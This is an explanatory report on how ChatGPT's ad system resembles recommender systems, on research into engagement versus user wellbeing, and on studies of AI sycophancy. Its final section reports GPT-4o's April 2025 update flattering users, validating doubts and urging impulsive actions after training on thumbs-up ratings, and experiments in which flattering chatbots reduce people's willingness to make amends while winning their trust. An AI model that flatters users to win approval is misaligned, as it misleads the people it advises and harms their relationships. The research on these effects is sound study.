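# What recommender-system research predicts for ad-funded personal assistants with long-term memory

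## What is an ad-funded personal assistant, and how is it like a recommender system?

An ad-funded personal assistant is a conversational AI system that is free or cheap to use because advertisers pay at least part of the cost. The best-known example is OpenAI's ChatGPT, which answers questions, drafts text, compares products and gives advice. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. ChatGPT also has a long-term memory, which keeps facts about a user, summaries and past chats for use in later conversations. Someone who mentioned a nut allergy in March can ask for a dinner recipe in October and get one without nuts.

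A recommender system selects and orders items for a user, such as posts, videos or products, by predicting how the user will respond to them. Facebook's feed and YouTube's suggested videos both work this way. Advertisers pay for many of the largest recommender systems, and researchers have spent about two decades studying what happens when companies tune them to increase clicks and viewing time. We can apply that research to assistants that carry ads and remember their users only to the extent that the two kinds of system are built alike. The part of ChatGPT that picks the ads is very similar to a recommender system, but the part that writes the replies is less similar.

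### How a recommender system works

A large video platform has too many videos to examine each one every time somebody opens the app, so it chooses recommendations in stages. The first stage, called retrieval or candidate generation, narrows the whole catalogue to a few hundred videos. A common technique is to represent each user and each video as an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. A model learns these embeddings so that users end up close to the videos they tend to watch, and the platform then looks up the videos nearest to the user. An exact search would take too long, so the platform uses an index that quickly finds most of the nearest videos.

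A slower and more careful model takes over from there. For each candidate it estimates how this particular user would respond: the chance that they watch to the end, press "like", share the video or hide it. It works from the user's past behaviour, the video's record with other people, and circumstances such as the time of day. The system then multiplies each predicted response by a weight and adds up the results:

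score = (weight₁ × chance of response₁) + (weight₂ × chance of response₂) + …

The weights reflect how much the company values each response, and changing them can change which video ranks first. As an invented example, suppose a platform gives a completed view a weight of 1, a share a weight of 5 and a hide a weight of −20. A cooking lesson has a 40% chance of a completed view, a 1% chance of a share and a 0.1% chance of a hide, so it scores 0.40 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.43. An angry political clip has chances of 30%, 5% and 0.5%, so it scores 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.45. The clip ranks first, even though fewer people would finish it and five times as many would hide it. If the company cuts the weight on shares from 5 to 4, the cooking lesson ranks first for the same user, by 0.42 to 0.40.

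After scoring, the system sorts the candidates and applies rules such as a limit on how many videos from one channel may appear in a row. It also leaves slots for ads, which usually go through a separate auction. Then it records what the user does. These records, called engagement signals, become the training data for the next version of the model. They contain responses only to the videos the system showed, so if it never offers someone a documentary, it collects no direct evidence about whether that person would have liked one.

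### How an assistant remembers one user

The language model at the core of an assistant carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Training fixes its parameters, and it computes each reply from the text in its context, which includes the provider's instructions, the conversation so far and anything else the surrounding software adds. Long-term memory comes mostly from that software, which stores information and adds it to the context of later conversations.

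One way to do this is to save short notes. When a user mentions that the gap in their kitchen is only 45 centimetres wide, the model writes a one-line note, and the software saves it under the user's account and adds it to the context of later chats. Another way is to keep the old conversations. The software can condense them into a running summary, or it can search them for passages related to a new question, often with the same kind of embeddings that a video platform uses, and add those passages to the context. ChatGPT has both saved memories and a "reference chat history" setting, which lets it refer to earlier conversations. Its Temporary Chat mode doesn't use memory or add to it.

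Suppose the person with the narrow kitchen comes back some months later and asks which dishwasher to buy. ChatGPT retrieves the note about the gap, a $600 budget from a conversation about moving house, and a complaint about a baby who wakes at the slightest noise. It can now recommend a quiet, slim, fairly cheap machine without the user having to repeat any of this. People want assistants to have memory because of this convenience.

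A feed also holds a profile of its user, but it has to infer most of it from behaviour. A video platform may work out from viewing habits that somebody is fitting a kitchen, whereas the user may have told an assistant this directly, along with the reason, the budget and the deadline. OpenAI emphasises this to marketers in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), saying that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, explain their priorities and constraints, and discover, weigh and decide on products in one place.

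### How ChatGPT picks an ad

As of late 2026, OpenAI shows ads to ChatGPT users on the Free plan and on Go, a low-priced paid plan, but not to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. Its engineers described the ad stack, the programs that choose and deliver ads, in "How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance", which OpenAI's *Engineering* page dates 21 October 2026. A day later, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) set out the main steps.

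Whatever the user's settings, the ad system can use the current chat and the user's general location and language to choose ads. Advertisers supply the title, text and landing page of each ad, their targeting choices, and "context hints", which describe the conversations or topics where a product might be relevant. The hints help with matching, but an advertiser cannot use them to buy a guaranteed place in a particular conversation.

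The remaining signals depend on two switches in the settings. If "Personalize ads" is on, the system may also use the person's history with earlier ads, such as which ones they hid or engaged with. The second switch, "Past chats and memory", controls whether it may also use earlier conversations and saved memories. ChatGPT can save memories and use them in this way only if its memory feature is on too. With everything on, the ad system could use the narrow gap and the sleeping baby to choose ads. Users who turn personalisation off still see ads, but OpenAI says it will not use other chats, ad history or stored topics to choose them. At launch, the company did not show personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

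Memory can inform an ad directly, but it can also do so through the assistant's replies. OpenAI lists the current chat, "including personalized model responses", among the signals that come with personalisation. If ChatGPT consults its memory and writes, "Since your gap is only 45 centimetres, look at slimline models," the ad system can use that sentence as it would use anything the user typed.

Retrieval comes next, and it closely resembles the first stage of a video feed. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, then looks these up in approximate-neighbour indexes to find ads that might fit. A language model that OpenAI has trained further for the purpose then interprets the chat and nominates candidates, a step that feeds have traditionally lacked. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a custom "orchestrator"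 that infers what a user wants over several turns of conversation. This is an advantage over matching keywords because later questions can clarify what the user wants. Someone who asks how dishwashers work may be doing homework, but if they go on to ask about noise levels and then delivery times, they are probably about to buy one.

The system then checks the nominated ads for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Other checks enforce the advertiser's targeting, OpenAI's policies and the campaign's budget, or remove duplicates. OpenAI also rules out ads near conversations on sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. An auction decides which of the remaining ads wins and what the advertiser pays. According to EconoTimes, the language model does not make this decision.

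A last check can hold back the winning ad if it is inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise, the ad appears below ChatGPT's reply with a label and a neutral introduction written by a separate model. The programs and models that handle advertising are separate from those that write the replies, so an advertising failure does not delay an answer. OpenAI also promises that ads do not influence the content of answers, which it calls answer independence.

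ChatGPT's memories can help select an ad, but OpenAI says that viewing, clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to those memories. By default, the model that writes the replies has no access to the ad shown beneath them. If a user chooses "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, the model gains access to it, and the conversation that follows may influence later chats like any other.

OpenAI also offers advertisers two tools, Pixel and the Conversions API, that report what people do outside ChatGPT after clicking an ad, such as whether they buy something. OpenAI uses these reports to measure campaigns and improve their results. It says that by August 2026, campaigns priced by the click or aimed at a particular outcome made up the majority. Like a feed, ChatGPT's ad system therefore predicts a response, shows an item, records what happened and adjusts.

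### What the auction rewards

The advertiser version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". "Relevance-weighted" means that the winner depends on how well the ad fits as well as on the bid, so the highest bid can lose. "Second-price" means that the winner pays only as much as it takes to beat the runner-up. Advertisers can pay for views or for clicks. Those who pay for clicks set a maximum price per click, and OpenAI suggests starting at $3 to $5.

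OpenAI's help page gives no formula, but the textbook version of such an auction is simple. It measures relevance by the predicted click rate, and it gives each ad a score equal to the bid multiplied by that rate. Take two makers of dishwashers, with illustrative numbers:

- The first bids $4 per click, and 3% of people who see its ad would click on it. Its score is $4 × 0.03 = $0.12.
- The second bids $3 per click, and 5% would click. Its score is $3 × 0.05 = $0.15.

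The second company wins despite its lower bid. For each click, it pays the bid that would have matched its rival's score of $0.12. At a click rate of 5%, that is $0.12 / 0.05 = $2.40. The assistant's provider therefore earns an average of 0.05 × $2.40 = $0.12 each time it shows the ad. This always equals the runner-up's score in this kind of auction, because the winner's click rate cancels out.

Now suppose the assistant has more information about its users and can match both ads to more suitable people, so that both click rates rise by a fifth, to 3.6% and 6%. The scores become $0.144 and $0.18. The winner still pays $2.40 per click ($0.144 / 0.06), but more people click, so the provider's revenue per ad shown rises 20%, from $0.12 to $0.144, with the same advertisers and bids.

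This result depends on both click rates rising. If better knowledge of the user raises only the winning ad's rate to 6% and the other stays at 3%, the winner's price falls to $2.00 per click and the provider still earns $0.12, so the advertiser gets the whole benefit. Memory is therefore worth most to a provider when several advertisers are competing for the same kind of user, because it is then likely to raise the runner-up's click rate too. This is probably the normal situation on a platform with many advertisers, at least for common products like dishwashers.

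The textbook score also doesn't measure whether the purchase was a good idea. A click counts the same whether the buyer is delighted with the dishwasher or sends it back a week later. OpenAI says its own system aims to maximise value for users as well as advertisers, and a measure of relevance could include more than clicks. What the system learns to show would depend heavily on how much more the measure includes.

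### How big the business is, and what Google and Meta do

OpenAI has expanded its advertising quickly. A May update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced pilots in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. That month, OpenAI also introduced a self-service tool that lets small businesses buy ads without an agency. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. It also says that over 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, which looks like a slip, since it also reports 63 countries in September, and 63 plus 26 is 89. The article also compares the 100,000 advertisers with 20,000 in late August, which would be a fivefold rise in under two months. But OpenAI's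 figure counts everyone who has advertised since the launch in February, so the number active at any one time is probably lower.

On 31 August, OpenAI reported that its advertising revenue had reached an annualised rate of $1 billion, meaning that a full year at that pace would bring in $1 billion. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gives the company's goals as $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. The 2026 goal looks very hard to reach. If revenue only reached the $1 billion pace at the end of August, OpenAI had earned at most about $560 million from ads by then. It would need nearly $2 billion more in the last four months of the year, which is roughly six times the August pace.

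The second goal is more relevant to incentives. A billion dollars a year across a billion weekly users is about a dollar per person, counting subscribers who see no ads. A hundred billion dollars across today's 1.2 billion users would be more than $80 per person. Some of that could come from new users, and some from showing more ads in more places. The rest would have to come from earning more on each ad, and the auction example suggests that knowledge of the user is valuable for that.

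OpenAI is also adding new forms of advertising. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that people can talk to after clicking an ad. In November the company let advertisers manage campaigns through two outside firms, Magnite and PubMatic, but OpenAI still decides which ads appear and where, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026).

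Google and Meta, which both earn most of their money from advertising, have taken different approaches. Google was already selling ads around the AI-written answers in its search engine, but it kept them out of Gemini, its assistant app. In January 2026 it said it had no current plans to change this (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*), which does not rule out ads in Gemini later.

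Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise the posts and ads they see on its platforms. In Meta's example, a person chats with the assistant about hiking and later sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. The company said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, health or political views to choose ads, and it left the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea out of the initial launch. Meta's assistant can therefore contribute to its advertising business without displaying ads, by supplying a conventional recommender system with better information about users.

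### The feed and the assistant side by side

ChatGPT's ad system has nearly all the parts of a recommender system, so findings about recommenders should apply to it fairly directly. ChatGPT's replies are less like recommendations, because the language model writes each one from scratch instead of choosing from a ranked set of finished items. The user has also asked for something specific, whereas a feed has to predict what the user wants. And the user normally gets one answer instead of a screen of options, which may give that answer more influence than any single post in a feed.

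The resemblance on this side is in how providers train the model. After the model has learned from a large body of text, people or other models rate its replies, and the provider adjusts it to write replies that would get high ratings. Ratings from careful reviewers have little to do with engagement. But if the provider relies on thumbs-up clicks from ordinary users, or on whether they return the next day, it is tuning replies to engagement signals much as a video platform tunes its feed. OpenAI says that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

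| Part of the system | Feed | Assistant's ads | Assistant's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show | Existing posts or videos | Existing ads | Text that the model composes |
| How it narrows the choice | Retrieval by embeddings | Retrieval, then nomination by a language model | The user's request |
| What it knows about the user | Viewing and clicking history | Current chat; with the right settings, ad history, past chats and memories | Current chat, plus past chats and memories if memory is on |
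| What decides the outcome | Weighted sum of predicted responses | Bid and relevance, in an auction | Training on ratings of earlier replies |
| What the user sees | A ranked list | A labelled ad below the reply | Usually one answer |
| New data it collects | Views, likes, shares, hides | Clicks, hides, purchases | Further messages, ratings, return visits |

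## Does what people engage with match what serves them?

What people engage with only partly matches what serves them, and the size of the gap depends on the content. A feed ranks items by predicted responses, so it serves its users well if people mostly respond to things that are good for them. Economists call this assumption revealed preference. Under it, someone who watches a video to the end has shown that they wanted to watch it. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon argued that the most popular recommender systems maximise things like clicks and time spent, which are "only weakly correlated with what users care about". They also blamed these systems for addiction, damaged relationships and political radicalisation. In October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for these harms was weak. Both the essay and the correction hold up fairly well. Researchers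 have found gaps between what people engage with and what they say they want, but the average harm to wellbeing looks small.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) open *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have assumed much more safely that the guest wanted more.

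Kleinberg and colleagues model a person scrolling through a feed as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self judges what the visit is worth. After each item, the impulsive self reacts first. With probability p it wants another, and the person continues without really deciding to. Otherwise, the reflective self chooses whether to stay. They call p the "moreishness" of the content.

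The reflective self does want some of the feed. After each item, it stays interested with probability q, and while it is interested, each item is worth v on average. For every item, the person also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. Once the reflective self loses interest, further items are worth nothing and the person still gives up W for each one, but they can't leave until an item fails to tempt the impulsive self.

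A session therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and an unwanted part, which lasts p/(1 − p) items. Adding them up gives:

average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The wanted part then lasts five items and is worth 5 in total. If the company changes nothing except the moreishness of the content, this happens:

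| Moreishness (p) | Average session length | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 items | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 items | 0 |

Beyond 5/6, the value of a visit is negative. The user's reflective self can foresee this, so the user stops visiting. A company that tracked session length would see it double and then suddenly drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions gives the user exactly zero value.

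Now suppose the company instead improves the content, so that the reflective self stays interested for longer. If q rises from 0.8 to 8/9 and p stays at 0, the average session again lasts nine items, but it is worth 9 to the user. The company therefore can't tell from length alone whether a nine-item session is worth 9 or 1.

The company in this model has no advertisers and wants only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it assumes that their behaviour directly reveals their preferences. Advertising revenue would give it a reason not to examine that assumption too closely. The model doesn't measure how moreish real feeds are, so finding that out requires asking users.

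### What Twitter's ranking added

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that covered the screen while it collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

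The chronological set matters because somebody who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under almost any ranking. Comparing the two sets let the researchers separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's choices about whom to follow.

The differences are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely answers normally vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They made readers angrier (by 0.27) but also a little happier (by 0.12).

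Participants said they wanted the engagement feed's tweets slightly more than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. They wanted its political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed, so the ranking increased use while showing people tweets they said they wanted only slightly more overall.

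The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they judged tweets one at a time in a survey, which is not how people normally read Twitter. Stated preferences can also be unreliable, because a person may sincerely ask for more science and then find it dull. But if the engagement feed had simply been giving people what they wanted, they probably would not have rated its political tweets lower.

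### Paying people to leave

A more drastic way to test whether a platform serves its users is to take it away from some of them. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, did this before the 2018 US midterm elections. They asked 2,743 Facebook users for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Among those who named less than $102, they paid a random subset to do so and compared them with the rest.

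Deactivating Facebook freed up about an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone, and also more time with friends and family. An index of happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety improved by 0.09 standard deviations. About 80% agreed that deactivation had been good for them, and several weeks after the experiment they were still using the Facebook app 22% less than the comparison group.

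In a sample weighted to match Facebook's American users, the median person wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, and the average was $180. After a month away, the amount people wanted for another month fell by at most 14%. So a typical participant thought leaving had done them good but still wanted a substantial payment to do it again.

The price may reflect a habit, as with the guest and the chips. Or questions about mood may miss some of what people get from Facebook. Those who left knew less about recent news, by 0.19 standard deviations, and became more likely to think that people would miss Facebook if they used it less. Allcott and colleagues don't settle which measure should take priority.

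*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and much larger pair of experiments, conducted before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The outside academics worked with researchers at Meta under an agreement that gave the academics the final say over the analysis and the text. One group could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks, while the comparison group got $25 for staying off for one week.

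Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The average change across both platforms is equivalent to about 3.8% of people going from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological interventions, including cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness, achieve an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%. Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram, 0.111 standard deviations, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

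These results make a large average harm unlikely, at least over a few weeks and among the sort of people who volunteer. (Fewer than 1% of those invited completed the study.) They are less informative about ranking, because people who deactivate Facebook lose their friends' photos and local groups along with the algorithm, and the experiment measures only the net effect. Phone tracking also showed that participants moved about three quarters of their freed Facebook time, and all of their freed Instagram time, to other apps. Some of it went to TikTok and YouTube, so the experiments were partly comparing one feed with another. A Facebook that kept the friends but ranked posts differently might be much better for its users than either the current version or deactivation, but deactivation experiments can't test that.

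### The sleep reminder that kept people up

A company that wants to reduce a habit its ranking encourages might add a message telling people to stop. One of China's largest short-video platforms tried this in spring 2022, and *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies the effects. The platform had 28 celebrities record short, friendly clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, it raised these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, stopping for each user once they had received one.

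The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first sample received a reminder, against 2% of the second. During the campaign, late-night use in the first sample was 14.75% higher than in the second, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to what they call forced exploration. A feed learns only from what it shows, so if it underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it gets little evidence that could correct the mistake. The campaign showed a celebrity to people who rarely saw one. Many of them watched, the system recorded their responses as engagement, and its later recommendations shifted to match.

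The feeds fit this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the first sample's feeds contained a larger share of games, anime and sports, which tend to appear in the feeds of people who like celebrity videos, and a smaller share of books, cars and news. Live-stream viewing, which the boosted ranking did not cover, stayed the same, which counts against the idea that the celebrities had simply made people like the app more.

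But the feed changed only slightly. Games went from about 3.9% to 4.1% of recommendations, which seems too little to explain a 15% rise in late-night use. Luo and colleagues think the system also got better at picking videos within each category. This is plausible but harder to observe, and they can't fully rule out that the clips worked as advertisements. Their figures also imply that late-night use nearly doubled among people who received a reminder because of the campaign. That is a very large effect for one clip of under thirty seconds, and it would be good for another platform to repeat the experiment.

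The campaign was supposed to get people to bed, and it had the opposite effect. Nobody measured whether these users were worse off, and they may have been watching videos they liked better. A recommender trained on engagement signals records that a viewer watched a sleep reminder and kept scrolling, but not whether the viewer agreed with the reminder and wished they had acted on it. Any wellbeing message a company puts into such a feed also becomes training data for it.

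### Ranking by something better

An alternative is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated and keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. The resulting feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than Twitter's engagement feed.

It was also less partisan, but the reason is discouraging: it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the opponents remained about as common as before. Apparently people will, on reflection, endorse some hostility if it is aimed at the other side. The researchers then tried using hostility to break ties, ranking the calmer of two equally wanted tweets higher. This version greatly reduced the hostile content without giving people more from their own side.

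A simulation can't show how much time people would spend with such a feed. In practice, users rarely fill in surveys or press buttons like "Do not recommend", so a platform ranking by stated preference would have to predict most of the answers from a small number of real ones.

Language models offer a way around this, because they can judge a post by qualities that clicks don't record. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) summarises work in which Kolluri and colleagues used them to let people re-rank their feeds in real time by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

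The largest field test of alternative rankings is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition in which researchers proposed new ranking algorithms. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested three of the entries and two algorithms of their own on 9,386 people. A browser extension rearranged each person's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, while a control group kept the normal ranking. The five algorithms were as follows:

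- One moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- One replaced political posts with posts that contradict stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced them with posts that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value.
- One added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources, matched to the person's interests.

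Taken together, the new rankings reduced daily use per person by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and increased it by about 19 seconds on X. They also slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties.

The surprising result is on X, where four of the five algorithms appeared to increase the time people spent. If X's ranking had already been the best possible for engagement, any change would have reduced that time. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every change a platform makes to benefit society would hurt its business. That's encouraging, but the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

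The researchers detected no benefit to the users themselves from the new rankings. Wellbeing didn't change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of that decline came from two algorithms, one that added news and one that challenged stereotypes. Both inserted posts from accounts people didn't follow, and news can be upsetting. The algorithm that moved up constructive posts and moved down toxic ones reduced partisan hostility without a statistically significant decline in people's experience. A ranking that is good for society may still be unpleasant to read, so a company that stops optimizing for engagement has to decide whose benefit to aim for.

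That choice matters even more when a language model does the ranking, because it can rank the same list of videos for very different aims. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had three language models reorder the 30 videos that YouTube suggested at each step in the viewing histories of 97 Americans. Under the first set of instructions, the model only had to match the person's recent viewing. Under the second, it had to keep the list relevant, vary the topics and viewpoints, and move conspiratorial or extreme videos down.

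The researchers measured how often a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above a randomly chosen other one. Their main results cover viewing histories that leaned right, since the data contained few that leaned left:

| Ranking | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Match the viewing history | 61% | 62% | 50% |
| Match it, with limits | 43% | 29% | 24% |

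For people who had already been watching such videos, two of the three models moved more of them to the top. GPT-5.6 Sol did not, possibly because of safeguards OpenAI had built into it. With the second set of instructions, all three models moved the videos down.

The limits removed most of the extra relevance the models had gained under the first instructions, but the resulting lists were still at least as relevant as YouTube's own order. No viewer saw these lists, so their effect on watch time is unknown. The labels were also rough, since human judges disagreed with the automatic labeller on about 38% of the videos it had marked as conspiratorial or extreme.

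### When engagement is a fair guide

Engagement signals still have some value. Twitter users slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, even though they disliked the political tweets it showed, so the ranking probably did better with non-political tweets. The prices people put on Facebook are also hard to attribute to compulsion alone. At an average of $180 each, its 172 million American users would have wanted about $31 billion to give it up for four weeks. Even if habit inflates that figure several times over, the remaining value is large.

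Whether engagement matches what serves people depends largely on what the service is for. In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, Griffith recalls building a recommender for a job site about twelve years earlier. It used an ordinary engagement signal, suggesting jobs that people with similar viewing histories had looked at, and it worked very well. Griffith attributes this to the fact that employers were paying, and they wanted suitable applicants as much as applicants wanted suitable jobs. Time spent on the site would have been a terrible target, because a person who finds a good job stops visiting. This is one engineer's recollection, but it shows that one engagement signal can serve users where another would work against them.

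On an entertainment feed, the same signal can be a good guide up to a point and a bad one after it. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a case where more tempting items are also more valuable, as a funnier video is both harder to stop watching and better to have watched. If, in the earlier example, the average value of an item rises from 2 towards 3 as moreishness (p) rises from 0 towards 1, the value of a session climbs from 5 to about 6.5 at around p = 0.55. It then falls back to 5 at p = 0.8 and to zero just above 0.9. Sessions get longer throughout, from 5 items to more than 14. A company that increases engagement therefore helps its users until p reaches about 0.55 and harms them after that. To find that point, it would need other evidence, such as asking people a week later whether they were glad they had watched.

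## Do assistants show the same gap between approval and benefit?

Assistants show this gap most clearly when people ask them for personal advice. In experiments, people rate flattering advice more highly, trust it more and expect to return for more of it, even though it leaves them less willing to make up after a quarrel. The evidence on general wellbeing is weaker, and most trials have found small effects or none. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' ratings, which it withdrew within days.

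### How thumbs-up ratings made ChatGPT flatter people

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Several ratings, called reward signals, shape the model's replies. They cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The result depends on how much each signal counts, as with the weights in a feed's ranking formula.

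The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests).

To see how this can happen, suppose a candid reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' clicks, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. If clicks make up 10% of the total, the candid reply wins by 0.68 to 0.53. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.65 to 0.60. The order flips once clicks count for more than 40%, even though each reply's scores on the two signals stay the same.

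Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease.

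The A/B test was a poor check on this mistake because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and usage patterns, which reflect much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. If people like flattery, both the training and the test will favour it.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

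In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. On 2 May it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also said that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier.

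*GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that "including thumbs up data at all is risky". But the ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and discarding them would make it harder to notice when a model is unhelpful.

OpenAI has since moved on to newer models, so the episode is better evidence about the training method than about ChatGPT today. But the flattery wasn't limited to one bad update.

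### What flattering advice does to people

The most thorough study of the subject, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than humans did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

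These tests ran between March and August 2025, according to the preprint of the same work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They included a version of GPT-4o from before the April update and GPT-5, which came after it. All of these models are now more than a year old, and the averages don't measure how much any company has improved.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

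On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. A company that compared the two versions by any of these last three measures would have chosen the flattering one.

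In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger, with willingness to make amends falling by 28% and 21%, compared with 10% in the live chats. People who were told that the reply came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, which is an important weakness. They compared the flatterer with a chatbot told to disapprove, so some of the 13% may reflect a dislike of being scolded. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement. The live chats also dealt with deliberately ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right. This is less of a worry for the imagined conflicts, where the crowd had already judged the person to be wrong.

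Whether people eventually tire of flattery matters for OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction, but a single conversation can't show this. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, report five studies with 3,075 participants. One study lasted three weeks, and by the end people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions.

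When Ibrahim and colleagues offered people a choice of response styles, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better. This suggests that asking users how satisfied they are with an assistant, even after several weeks, could miss much of the harm. That harm appears in users' other relationships, and the assistant may even look better compared with those relationships.

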